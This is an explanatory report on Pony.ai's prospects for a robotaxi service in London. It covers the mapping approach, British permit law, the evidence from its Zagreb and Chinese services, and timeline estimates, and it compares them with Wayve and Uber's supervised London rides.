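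Unwritten customs are harder. When two drivers meet on a street with room for only one, one of them often flashes the headlights to settle who goes first. Under the Highway Code a flash means only "I am here", but many drivers use it to mean "after you". Pony.ai would need examples of such encounters, and the road users in its simulator would have to behave like Londoners.

The streets also need mapping, as in Manchester. Pony.ai says it has cut the time needed to enter a new city from six months to half a month. It doesn't define what a car can do by then, but entering a city can't mean running a driverless public service there. In Zagreb, the first driverless rides came five months after the supervised service opened.

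### With or without detailed maps

Wayve, Uber's other London supplier, trains its system to drive without detailed maps. The system uses a network trained end to end, which must work out the road layout from live sensor data. Wayve's London cars are Ford Mustang Mach-Es, according to Lewis (2026) in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*.

Peng argues for maps on the grounds that people also find familiar roads easier to drive. A map can show the car a stop line hidden under a lorry or a side road behind a hedge. The car can also check its sensors against the map and slow down if the map shows a pedestrian crossing that the cameras don't detect.

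The disadvantages are that maps cost money to make and take work to keep current. After roadworks, a map may show a lane that no longer exists, and a system that relies on it too heavily could drive worse than one with no map. Wayve avoids this problem and can, in principle, move into a new city without surveying every street first. But if its software misses a faded marking, there is no stored record to correct the error. Engineers can also find it harder to work out why a single large network made a mistake.

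Detailed maps seem a reasonable choice for a robotaxi service in one part of London, because the operator has a limited number of streets to survey and its own cars drive them every day. Wayve's approach has a bigger advantage for a company that wants its software to work almost anywhere. The two designs may also be more similar than they sound. Peng told Cheng that Pony.ai's maps are "lightweight", and the company says its newer software could reduce its reliance on them.

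### What a company's own description can establish

Pony.ai's documents are good evidence of what is in the car. Most of the sensors are visible from outside, and the company is unlikely to have made up the backup power supply it describes in its annual report. The documents also help explain the engineers' choices, such as using cheaper lidars and trying to compensate in software.

Pony.ai's published descriptions are much weaker evidence of how well the car drives. In a heading in its annual report, for example, the company says it has achieved "zero critical missing", meaning that the software never overlooks anything important. In the text beneath, it says only that the software is designed to be capable of this, and it gives no number of missed objects or miles driven. The published descriptions also don't include how often the cars brake for nothing or stop in a live lane. Those numbers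 would have to come from records of driving on real roads, ideally checked by somebody outside the company.

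## What British law requires before passengers can ride

A company can put a self-driving car on London's roads in three ways. It can test the car with a safety driver and no passengers. It can license the car as a *private hire vehicle*, the pre-booked kind that includes ordinary Ubers, and carry paying passengers with a licensed driver at the wheel. Or it can apply to the government's pilot scheme for driverless vehicles. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licenses its taxis and private hire vehicles. The table shows how the rules would apply to one Pony.ai car.

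| | Testing | Private hire | Driverless pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the driver's seat | Safety driver | Safety driver with a private hire licence | Nobody |
| Paying passengers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides | Nobody: no special permit | TfL | The transport secretary, through two agencies, with TfL's consent |
| Who answers for a crash | The safety driver | The licensed driver | The car's insurer pays the victims |

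### Testing with a safety driver

Pony.ai doesn't need a special permit to test in London, as Connick explained in *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (2026), a letter from the Department for Transport to the London Assembly. The car must be roadworthy and insured, and someone with the right driving licence must be ready to take control at any moment. Under the government's code of practice, the company should also train its safety drivers, record data from the cars and prepare a *safety case*, a document setting out the evidence that the tests are safe. The code isn't legally binding, but a court may take a breach of it into account after a crash.

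The code encourages companies to work with TfL, but TfL can't stop the tests. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) describes the government as giving permission for them, but according to Connick, a company needs no permission as long as it obeys ordinary traffic law. So if Pony.ai still hadn't begun testing in London by mid-November, a queue for test permits can't have been the reason. The company may have been waiting for cars, staff or insurance.

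During a test, the safety driver is in the same legal position as any other driver, even when the software is steering. For that reason, the car doesn't count as "self-driving" in law, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities. If the car hits a pedestrian, the police could prosecute the safety driver for careless driving, and the pedestrian would normally claim on the car's motor insurance. The safety driver may be outside the vehicle if they can take over the driving. Pony.ai's remote assistants can't, so its test cars need someone on board.

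### Paid rides with a licensed driver

Pony.ai could charge for supervised rides under the existing minicab rules. TfL (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the car, the driver and the operator (the company that takes the bookings) must each have a licence from the same authority. Uber already has an operator's licence in London, so it would need licences only for Pony.ai's cars and their drivers. Verne, which takes bookings through its own app in Zagreb, would need its own operator's licence to do so in London.

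TfL licenses these cars as private hire vehicles, not as automated vehicles, as New Mobility News' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) pointed out. TfL is therefore not endorsing the software when it licenses a car. It does check equipment that companies add. Before TfL licensed Wayve's cars, experts found that the modifications, including six cameras, did not compromise passenger safety, according to Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences*. A Gen-7 car has many more sensors, so inspectors would have more to check. The code of practice for testing still applies to these trips, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

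According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the licensed driver must stay in the driver's seat and remains legally responsible for the whole trip, even while the software drives. After a crash, the driver's position is much the same as in testing, except that the driver could also lose their private hire licence and therefore their job.

This would probably be Pony.ai's quickest way to carry paying passengers in London, though the drivers' wages would make it an expensive one.

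### Four approvals for a driverless car

Companies have been able to apply to carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat since 15 May 2026, when Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and a set of permit regulations came into force. The requirements are in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), which the department can revise as it learns from early applications. A Pony.ai car would need:

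- approval of its construction from the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), so that the owner can register it;
- a *vehicle special order*, also from the VCA, which exempts the car from rules it can't obey;
- a place on the transport secretary's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves;
- an *automated passenger services permit*, or APS permit, from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already monitors lorry and bus operators.

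Pony.ai's choice of ordinary car models should help with construction approval. The department expects cars without a driver's seat or manual controls to have trouble getting approved, because the rules were written for vehicles that have them. Even with the Toyota, Pony.ai would probably need further approval for the equipment it adds. A BAIC or GAC model could take more work if its maker doesn't already sell it in Britain.

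The special order is needed partly because of a 1986 regulation on leaving vehicles unattended, which is hard to comply with when a car has nobody in it. The order applies to individual cars, which the VCA identifies by registration or chassis number. The company must also meet conditions, such as telling the VCA about certain hardware and software changes before making them. That could slow down a company like Pony.ai, which keeps retraining its software in simulation, although the VCA will decide case by case which changes require notice.

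To get on the list, a car must be able to drive itself safely and lawfully, at least in some circumstances, without anyone controlling or needing to monitor it. If the software works well only because a safety driver is watching, the car doesn't qualify.

The APS permit covers the passenger service. DVSA assesses whether the applicant is trustworthy, has enough money and can look after its passengers, including disabled people and anyone in danger during a ride. It may consider how the company has run services in other countries, so Pony.ai's record in Zagreb and China could count for or against it. The permit specifies the cars, the area and the period. Both ends of the trip from Paddington to Westminster would have to be inside that area. Applying is free for now, but the government intends to introduce fees.

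Pony.ai, Uber or a fleet partner could in principle hold the permit. The permit holder remains responsible for its contractors, including any that handle bookings or remote assistance. The financial evidence must also be in the applicant's name, so a small local fleet company couldn't cite Pony.ai's cash as its own, though it could offer a financial guarantee. Unless Pony.ai or Uber plans to apply, the missing fleet partner is therefore a legal gap as well as a commercial one.

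DVSA can also give APS permits to services with safety drivers. The drivers would need a taxi or private hire licence, but an authority outside London could issue it. Since the APS permit would still require TfL's consent, a company with access to Uber's operator licence has little reason to use one for supervised rides.

### Proving that the car is safe enough

To get the special order, Pony.ai would have to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and free from unreasonable risk. A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Department for Transport hasn't set a maximum number of crashes per million miles, and a car's safety is hard to measure against an imaginary careful driver, so the VCA has to use its judgement.

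The VCA bases much of that judgement on the company's safety case. Pony.ai might claim, for example, that its cars slow down beside parked vehicles in case they hide someone, such as a pedestrian about to step out between two vans in Hackney. It could support the claim with simulations, track tests and records of similar streets. The VCA would audit how the company produced this evidence, then run its own spot checks in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Pony.ai would also have to show that any simulator it used was suitable, so the VCA could ask how closely the simulated pedestrians in PonyWorld resemble real ones in London.

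A safety case can cover dangers too rare to appear in a few months of test driving. But the company writes it and chooses most of the evidence, and the examiners can check only a sample. The pilot guidance doesn't require the company to publish it, so outsiders may have to trust the VCA's judgement.

Remote staff may only advise the driving system. Pony.ai's assistants already work this way, but the company would still have to show that its mobile connection is fast and reliable enough, and show what the car does if it loses the signal. DVSA also assesses the operator's cyber security.

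### After a crash

Under the APS permit, if a driverless car hits a cyclist, the operator must notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 30 days. The 24-hour limit also covers vehicle fires, alleged safety defects and near misses that could reasonably have led to a collision. Traffic offences are less urgent, but the operator must report them "without unreasonable delay".

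More oddly, the Department for Transport lists a car's failure to bring itself to a safe stop as a non-critical incident, even though a robotaxi stranded in a live lane could be dangerous. An operator should probably treat such a failure as critical if it could have caused a collision, but the two categories overlap, so the classification is open to some argument.

These crash reports go to the regulators. Permit holders must also publish reports about their services, particularly on how they protect passengers and help older and disabled people, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to include crash figures. The department says it wants the public to be able to scrutinise the pilots and may publish some of the data itself, but whether Londoners will see every crash report is not settled.

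A cyclist injured by a robotaxi would claim against the car's insurer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable for an accident that a listed car causes while driving itself. The cyclist doesn't have to work out whether a bad sensor, a software error or poor maintenance was to blame. The insurer can argue that the cyclist was partly at fault, and it can try to recover what it pays from whichever company was responsible. Passengers aren't responsible for how the car drives.

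During the pilot, police and councils can deal with a robotaxi's traffic offences in the usual way, for instance by sending a penalty charge notice to its registered keeper. If the fleet partner is the registered keeper, it will receive the fine when Pony.ai's software drives in a bus lane at the wrong time. The companies can agree among themselves to pass on the cost, but they haven't published any such terms for London.

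### TfL's six weeks

For a taxi-like service, DVSA can't grant an APS permit without the consent of every taxi licensing authority in the area where the service would operate. In London that authority is TfL. To carry passengers from London to a village in Kent, the operator would also need consent from the council that licenses taxis there. The government doesn't expect services to cross licensing boundaries during the pilot.

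TfL has six weeks, beginning on the day of DVSA's written request, to consent or to refuse with written reasons. If DVSA asked on 1 March 2027, the period would end on 11 April. If TfL doesn't reply, or refuses without written reasons, the Act treats it as having consented. DVSA can still reject the application after that.

A properly reasoned refusal ends the application. The Act provides no specific right of appeal, although a company could use TfL's complaints procedures or ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. This gives the company less protection than a minicab operator, which can appeal to a magistrates' court if TfL refuses it a licence.

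The government's guidance for local authorities gives TfL wide discretion over what to consider, including how many cars the company wants to run, where they will park, how far they will drive empty and whether the service fits London's transport strategy. TfL doesn't need to assess whether the car can drive itself safely, because that is the VCA's job.

TfL can't limit the number of cars when it gives consent, so it has to negotiate any limit before DVSA formally asks for that consent. These talks have no time limit. If TfL tells Pony.ai that it would accept 50 cars but refuse 200, Pony.ai can change its application before the request is made. The permit will then list the cars that TfL agreed to.

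A permit holder that asks to add more cars needs TfL's consent again, under a similar procedure. But if a crash leads DVSA to consider suspending or restricting the service, TfL can only give its views. DVSA must consult the London boroughs, which control most of the city's streets, if the service is likely to affect them substantially, but they have no veto.

### No sign of a driverless permit by December 2026

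By early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had received or formally applied for an APS permit for London. The latest clear account is Wright's (2026) *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, which reported on 15 October that none of three prospective operators had applied: Waymo, Wayve with Uber, and the ride-hailing platform Freenow with Baidu. Wright didn't mention Pony.ai, which had announced its London plan only a week earlier.

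In July, the trade association techUK referred to "pilot applications" awaiting TfL's decision. That seems to conflict with Wright's report, but techUK may have meant Wayve's application for private hire licences, which TfL granted in August. An APS application would go to DVSA first. A company could also have applied since October without announcing it, and the early discussions with the VCA and DVSA are not public.

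TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but was still drafting it in October. The Transport Committee noted that TfL had given no publication date, and TfL does not appear to have published the guidance by early December.

Some people in the industry blame TfL for the wait. The government originally promised driverless services in London by spring 2026, and anonymous sources told the Financial Times that the missing guidance caused the delay. Kersley (2026), who spoke to companies, researchers and current and former TfL staff for *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, called that explanation too simple. He also pointed to disputes inside TfL, a political struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology.

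The law doesn't require a company to wait for TfL's guidance before applying. If DVSA asked for consent tomorrow, the six weeks would start, and TfL couldn't block the permit by not replying. But a company that applied now would have to guess what TfL wanted, and a wrong guess could end the application. The Transport Committee's chair said in August that she would not expect TfL to consent to fully driverless operation at that stage, according to a London Assembly statement. She doesn't make the decision, but companies have good reason to talk to TfL before they apply.

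Pony.ai can hardly write a convincing safety case for London before it has mapped the city's streets and tested its cars on them.

### Short permits now, new rules in 2027

An APS permit can last up to five years, the same as a private hire operator's licence. During the pilot, permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). In the consultation, 86 of the 137 respondents to this question supported shorter permits at first. One bus and coach operator favoured the five-year maximum because companies need time to recover their investment in vehicles, software and staff.

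Pony.ai spreads the cost of a car over six years, so an 18-month permit would cover only a quarter of the car's expected life. If DVSA refused to renew the permit, a London fleet partner that owned the cars could try to use them elsewhere, but right-hand-drive cars would be a poor fit for Zagreb. The partner would also have to plan early, because the renewal period opens six months before a permit expires and closes two months before. For a 12-month permit, the application would be due after six to ten months of service. If the decision comes late, the old permit stays valid in the meantime, up to the five-year limit.

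The government plans to bring the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into force in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary would then authorise a car under that act instead of listing it under the 2018 law. An *authorised self-driving entity*, probably the developer or manufacturer, would have to make sure the car continued to meet the safety standard. For trips with nobody in the driver's seat, a separately licensed operator would have to deal with breakdowns and other problems on the road.

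In London, Pony.ai could take on the first of these duties and the fleet partner the second, while any of the three companies could hold the APS permit. One company could also do all three. During the pilot, the permit holder and its partners must handle software updates, maintenance and emergencies between them. The 2027 rules would make it clearer whom to pursue when something goes wrong, which should help with a service split among three companies.

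Permits would then focus more on passengers, including accessibility and punctuality. The government also expects to make an APS permit compulsory for driverless passenger services. At present, a company could in theory use taxi or bus licensing instead, though the government warns in its guidance that this may be difficult. A new system of civil penalties would deal with traffic offences by authorised cars.

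### Who should hold the power?

The Transport Committee wants TfL to take over the permits when the full Act comes into force. In its October report, it recommended letting TfL issue and withdraw APS permits and limit fleet sizes, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The mayor, Sadiq Khan, is also lobbying for more powers and has raised the idea of a cap without suggesting a number.

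The committee's case is mainly about London's streets, where hundreds of empty robotaxis could delay buses or block a busy junction, and TfL would have to manage the results. TfL licenses taxis and minicabs and can act against operators that break its rules. But a car running under an APS permit is not legally a private hire vehicle, so TfL can't use its minicab powers against it. TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street".

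That slightly understates TfL's position, since TfL has a say over any later request for more cars. But if a company's existing cars kept blocking ambulances, TfL couldn't withdraw the company's permit itself and would have to persuade DVSA to act.

The government prefers a national permit. Connick gave two main reasons in his letter: safety standards should be the same across Great Britain, and the regulator needs specialist knowledge that would be hard to build up in every licensing authority. He also cited a finding by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, that existing licences are a poor fit for driverless vehicles. For example, if a rental car can drive itself to the customer's destination, the difference between a car club and a minicab begins to disappear.

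BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London employers, told the committee that companies need a clear and predictable way into the market, and that the mayor and TfL already play "a decisive role". If each city set its own rules, Pony.ai might have to prepare different applications for London and Manchester.

The argument for consistent safety standards is strong for the car itself, since Transport for London (TfL) and Greater Manchester would gain nothing by each examining the same braking software. But the Vehicle Certification Agency does that work, and could continue to do it if TfL issued the automated passenger services (APS) permit. The case for national control is weaker for the number of cars and where they wait between trips, because rules that suit Soho may not suit Salford.

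A sensible compromise would leave vehicle safety with the VCA and let TfL set conditions on fleet size and suspend a service that causes serious problems. DVSA could continue to check the operator's remote assistance and emergency plans. The main drawback would be that companies had to satisfy another regulator, and there would be some risk that local politics would decide which of them could operate. TfL has already refused to renew Uber's operator's licence twice, in 2017 and 2019, and the company had to go to court to keep working in London.

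Under the present rules, TfL can limit the total number of robotaxis only by refusing applications or requests to expand. If it approves Wayve, Waymo and Baidu first and then decides that London has enough robotaxis, Pony.ai could be shut out. With a formal cap, TfL could divide the places among companies, but it might set the total too low for any of them to make money.

In June, Connick said the government had no plans to change the roles but would keep them under review. Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, and Wright thinks the committee's argument should appeal to him as a supporter of devolution. Wright also reports that Burnham's team seems to have been uneasy about the pace of the rollout. The committee hasn't yet heard enough evidence to be convinced that London should welcome these services at all. On 3 December, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for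 autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on Khan and TfL to study a model led by public transport instead.

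## What Pony.ai's services in Zagreb and China show

If Pony.ai applies for a permit in Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) may consider its record abroad, which comes mainly from Zagreb and China. The Zagreb service has the same partners and Gen-7 system as the plan for Britain, but it is very small. Pony.ai publishes little about the safety of its large services in China.

### Zagreb with a safety driver

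Pony.ai's cars were already being tested on Zagreb's roads when Verne and its partners announced the service on 26 March 2026. Thirteen days later, passengers could book and pay for rides through Verne's app. According to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), the service ran from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. and covered about 90 square kilometres, including the wider city centre and the airport. That is about 6% of the area of Greater London. Pony.ai's announcement did not give a fare. The Next Web (2026) reported that safety drivers were on board.

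Few people could use the Zagreb service at first, although Pony.ai said it was open to "members of the public". It started with nine cars and took passengers from a waiting list, according to Juurikas (2026), in *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*. The list was still growing in June, according to Total Croatia News' *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service*. The cars joined Uber's app on 19 August. Customers who request an UberX or Comfort ride may get a robotaxi if one is available, with a licensed operator on board, according to Mehraj (2026), in *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe*.

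Verne had counted more than 5,000 rides by mid-October, or about 27 a day, according to *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje* (2026). If the fleet still had nine cars, each made about three trips a day, compared with the 23 that Pony.ai reports for its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. If the fleet had grown, each car made fewer. The Zagreb service is reasonable evidence that the three companies can run a service together, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a European fleet can cover its costs.

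The distance figures are odd too. Pony.ai and Verne said in September that the cars had driven more than 200,000 kilometres since April. Even with the higher number of rides from October, that is about 40 kilometres per ride, much farther than the distance across the service area. Most of the driving was probably testing, or trips without a customer on board. In its November results, Pony.ai again gave the distance as more than 200,000 kilometres, but up to 31 October. The cars could have driven anywhere from a few thousand to tens of thousands of kilometres in the seven weeks between the two figures.

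### Driverless rides to the airport

On 10 September, Pony.ai and Verne began carrying passengers with no safety driver on a 22-kilometre route linking Verne's headquarters and a business district with Zagreb's airport. *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026) describes the rides as tests for invited passengers and says the companies want to extend them to the whole Zagreb service area.

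Reports disagree about who can take these rides. Popa (2026) wrote in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* that passengers book the rides through Uber. But Matanović (2026) reported in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* that neither Uber's app nor Verne's offers the rides and that they are not yet commercial. Matanović's account fits the companies' own description, so it is probably correct. Verne's staff monitor the cars remotely.

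In October Verne let some journalists try the cars. One of them, Vitas, rode to the airport in the rain and called the car's behaviour flawless in *Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača*. The car's speed was capped at 80 km/h, so it avoided the bypass and took the road towards Velika Gorica, a town south of Zagreb. Another journey from the headquarters took about 17 minutes, according to Novi list's *Vozili smo se zagrebačkim robotaksijem* (2026). Covering the published length of 22 kilometres in that time would require an average of 78 km/h, which is hardly possible with an 80 km/h cap and junctions on the way. The published length may include both directions, or a detour that the journalists didn't take.

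These rides show that the car can complete a journey on wet roads with no one in the driver's seat. They are weak evidence of reliability because the company chose the route and the guests, and because a car that made a dangerous mistake once in every thousand trips would very likely have impressed those guests just as much.

The wider service also seems to be arriving later than planned. In June, Total Croatia News reported that Verne aimed to go fully driverless by the end of 2026. By October, the plan was to offer the public driverless rides from 2027, according to tportal's *Usluga bez vozača stiže na ulice Zagreba* (2026). Marko Pejković, Verne's chief executive, also told Vitas that Pony.ai's system had needed time to adapt because traffic laws and driving habits in Chinese cities are so different. He said the system's adaptation was now finished.

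### Two European firsts

The companies claim that Europe's first commercial robotaxi service started in Zagreb in April, and that Europe's first fully driverless robotaxi test rides with passengers on public roads took place there in September.

The April claim is plausible if cars with safety drivers count. Zagreb still had no commercial driverless service in December. The September claim covers driverless cars, but only those carrying invited passengers on a test route. Popa repeated it as fact, while Matanović attributed it to the companies. The September claim may well be true of robotaxis, but both articles rely on the companies' announcement rather than a survey of trials elsewhere in Europe.

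Being first in Zagreb gives Pony.ai no legal advantage in London. Croatia approved the rides under its national rules, and Popa notes that the only EU-wide approval for fully automated cars covers at most 1,500 cars a year. Britain is outside the EU system, so Pony.ai would still need all the required British approvals.

### Driverless service in four Chinese cities

Pony.ai said in September that it ran driverless commercial services in four Chinese cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen). Its network there already covered more than 2,000 square kilometres in June 2025, according to *Pony.ai Accelerates Gen-7 Robotaxi Deployment with Road Testing Launch in China's Guangdong*.

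Guangzhou gives the best idea of what a mature service might look like. Pony.ai used to have separate zones in the city centre and in Nansha, a district far to the south. After receiving a new licence in April 2026, it joined them into one area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, nearly two-thirds the size of Greater London. Passengers can use its app to book trips between the two. In Shenzhen, the cars serve Bao'an airport. In Shanghai, Pony.ai has added newly approved driverless cars to its service in the Pudong district. It has also begun deploying cars in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin (part of Zhuhai), but "deploying" could mean anything from mapping to carrying passengers.

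At the end of September, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis worldwide, most of them in China. The company says its vehicles have driven more than 100 million kilometres autonomously, over 40 million of them with nobody on board to take over. In June 2025 it put the total at 45 million. If it counted the same way both times, its vehicles drove more than half of the total distance in the following 15 months.

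Pony.ai launched its PonyPilot robotaxi service in Guangzhou in 2018, according to 虎嗅网, and began offering driverless rides to the public there in 2023. It took about as long in Beijing, going from road tests in 2018 to public driverless rides in 2023. But in 2018 Pony.ai was still developing the basic technology, and Chinese cities had not yet written rules for cars without drivers. A company that arrives in a new city with a working system should need less time, as the quicker start in Zagreb suggests.

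### Crashes, stoppages and a lost permit

Two incidents in Zagreb reached the press in 2026. One, filmed in August, was an encounter between a robotaxi and another car. Večernji.hr's *Prometni stručnjak analizirao incident s robotaksijem* reported that a traffic expert named Marušić thought the other driver had acted deliberately and warned against automatically assuming the video showed a mistake by the robotaxi. Marušić added that the robotaxi should be held responsible for any traffic rules it had broken. This was one expert's reading of a video, made without the data the car would have recorded.

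In November, a Verne robotaxi was in a collision at a junction. On 22 November, Butinović and Matanović (2026) reported in *FOTO Rimčev robotaksi sudjelovao u prometnoj nesreći, imamo reakciju iz Vernea* that the police and Verne were gathering information about the cause. Until the cause is established, the collision isn't evidence for or against the software, because a human driver can hit a robotaxi that is driving correctly, and a safety driver can make a mistake after taking over.

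There are more official findings from California, where Pony.ai used to test. In October 2021 one of its driverless test cars hit a central divider and a road sign in Fremont. Nobody was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless testing permit, and Pony.ai recalled three cars to correct a software fault. In 2022 the department also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers, because the company had failed to monitor their driving records. The crash involved an older system, so it is weak evidence of how Gen-7 drives. DVSA might ask about management problems like the one behind the 2022 decision if Pony.ai or a partner applied to run a service in London.

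The robotaxis that pulled over during the Beijing hailstorm of September 2025 responded correctly, but if a large London fleet did the same, it could block bus lanes and junctions across the city.

Pony.ai says its safety record keeps improving, and its main evidence is the fall in its insurance premiums. This is some evidence of safety, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. But premiums also depend on repair costs, the size of the fleet and how much the insurer wants the business. Pony.ai has not published the insurance claims behind its premiums, and a London insurer would have to consider different roads and compensation costs.

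### Why a trip count isn't a safety record

The 200,000 kilometres driven in Zagreb are too few to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. A motorist who drives 10,000 kilometres a year would take 20 years to cover that distance, and many people, including some fairly bad drivers, go that long without seriously injuring anyone. Nearly all of the Zagreb driving also seems to have been done with a safety driver on board, and the published totals of rides and kilometres don't show whether safety drivers prevented any crashes.

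Passengers gave the rides an average of 4.7 out of 5. That is a good sign for comfort and service, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because a passenger may give five stars without noticing that the car passed a cyclist too closely.

The 40 million driverless kilometres are a much larger sample, equal to about 4,000 years of driving for the same motorist. Readers could learn a lot about serious crashes from them if Pony.ai published the crashes too. The company would also have to separate Gen-7 from older cars and busy streets from quiet ones, because a million kilometres on wide roads at night would be a poor guide to safety on Oxford Street on a Saturday afternoon.

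For London, the most useful missing data would be:

- every collision, with its severity and whether the software was driving;
- how often safety drivers took over in Zagreb, and what would probably have happened if they hadn't;
- how often cars stopped in traffic or needed remote assistance, and how long they stayed there;
- the distance driven with and without a safety driver, by type of road, time of day and weather.

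Without these, an outsider can see that Pony.ai runs a real driverless business in China but can't tell how often it goes wrong. The company must already have much of this information and could show it to British regulators without publishing it.

### How similar are the roads?

The differences between the cities matter more for some parts of the driving task than for others.

| | Zagreb | Guangzhou and Shenzhen | London |
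|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Right | Right | Left |
| Streets | Broad avenues, trams and an old centre | Many wide modern roads, with dense older districts | Many narrow, irregular streets lined with parked cars |
| Cyclists and similar | Bicycles and electric scooters | Very large numbers of electric bikes | Many bicycles and rental e-bikes |
| Pedestrians | Must use a crossing if one is close | Must use a crossing where there is one | Can cross almost anywhere |
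| Weather | Cold winters with some snow | Hot, with violent summer rain and typhoons | Mild, with frequent rain and short winter days |

London's narrow and, as Newsday put it, convoluted streets are probably the biggest difference, because a robotaxi often has to negotiate with oncoming drivers for space. The driverless route in Zagreb gives little practice at this, since it runs through the southern outskirts to an airport, on roads where the car can drive at up to 80 km/h. London's streets create more chances for mistakes, but the 20 mph (about 32 km/h) limit in much of central London makes those mistakes less dangerous.

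The difference in pedestrian law may matter less than it sounds, because people in Chinese cities often cross where they shouldn't, and Pony.ai's cars have to stop for them whatever the law says. The cars have also driven for years in Guangzhou among electric bike riders who appear from behind, ignore lanes or come the wrong way. They have less experience with London's mixture of cycle lanes, bus lanes and delivery riders, but the basic ability to handle unpredictable riders should carry over.

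Weather is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Pony.ai already operates in Guangzhou, where storms are harsher than most London rain, and its Zagreb service will add experience of snow and fog this winter if the cars keep running in them. The Zagreb service opened in April and stopped at 9 p.m. each day, so most of its driving in the first few months was in daylight. A London service would have to cope with sunset before 4 p.m. in December and with people leaving pubs at midnight.

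Pony.ai's cars already drive on the left in Singapore. Its engineers will find it harder to prepare for how Londoners behave around the cars, including drivers who learn that a robotaxi will always give way.

### How long London might take

In Zagreb, the first driverless rides for invited passengers came five and a half months after the announcement that testing was under way. Testing had begun before the announcement, so the time from the start of testing to those rides was longer. Driverless rides for the general public are due in 2027, nine to 21 months after the announcement.

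If Pony.ai began testing in London in January 2027 and matched that pace, invited passengers could ride without a safety driver by mid-June, and the public from about October. That would be very fast, because Pony.ai would have to learn a city that is larger and harder to drive in while preparing a safety case and obtaining four approvals. The rules are also due to change in the second half of 2027.

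A more realistic range depends on four assumptions, which the Zagreb and Chinese timelines can inform but not settle.

| Assumption | Quicker case | Slower case |
|---|---:|---:|
| London road tests begin | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Testing before the final approvals | 12 months | 24 months |
| Further time to obtain the approvals | 3 months | 12 months |
| Driverless rides for invited passengers only | 4 months | 12 months |
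| **Driverless rides open to the public** | **August 2028** | **July 2031** |

The quicker case allows about twice as much testing time as the announced interval in Zagreb and assumes that Pony.ai does most of the paperwork during the tests. The slower case allows for a rejected safety case or a long negotiation with Transport for London (TfL). The range is about 19 months to four years from the first road test. The earlier half seems more likely, because Pony.ai already has a driverless system operating in several cities and will not have to repeat the five years it spent in Guangzhou. The range assumes that Pony.ai goes ahead with the plan and that nobody blocks it. A serious crash abroad, a refusal by TfL or a security restriction on Chinese cars could delay the service beyond 2031 or end the plan.

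Supervised rides could come much sooner. Under the private hire rules, Pony.ai could probably offer them in 2027, after a few months of testing.

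## What other companies' cars have done in London

Uber and Wayve already offer Londoners the kind of supervised ride that Pony.ai could probably offer in 2027. Their service opened on 3 September 2026 and seems to be the only one to have carried paying passengers in robotaxis in London. Waymo and Baidu are only testing their cars on the city's streets.

### Wayve's cars on Uber's app

In August 2026, TfL approved a one-year trial of up to 15 cars that use Wayve's software, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Uber owns and runs the cars, and a driver with a private hire licence sits at the wheel of each one. CBS News and The Irish Times reported that all 15 cars were available at first, but Kersley put the number at 12. He may be right, since Uber didn't have to use every car that TfL had approved.

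A passenger can't order one of these cars directly. Uber's app may offer one to anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort ride, and the passenger can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives, according to Uber (2026). Passengers can improve their chances of getting one by changing a setting in the app. The fare is the same as for an ordinary ride, though the app doesn't ask for a tip, as The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* noted. The cars can go anywhere in London except the airports.

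The chance of getting a Wayve car is small. Kersley put the number of other licensed drivers on Uber's app in London at 45,000, or about 3,000 for every Wayve car. More than 140,000 people had signed up to try the service by the time it opened. Even if each of the 15 cars made 23 trips a day, as Pony.ai's do in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, giving everyone on the list one ride would take more than 13 months.

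### What journalists saw from inside the cars

Wayve let some journalists try its cars before the service opened. In Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*, the car drove through north London for about 40 minutes without the driver's hands on the wheel. It then had to turn right into a busy street while a parked black cab blocked the view to the left. The car crept out until there was a gap, then joined the traffic.

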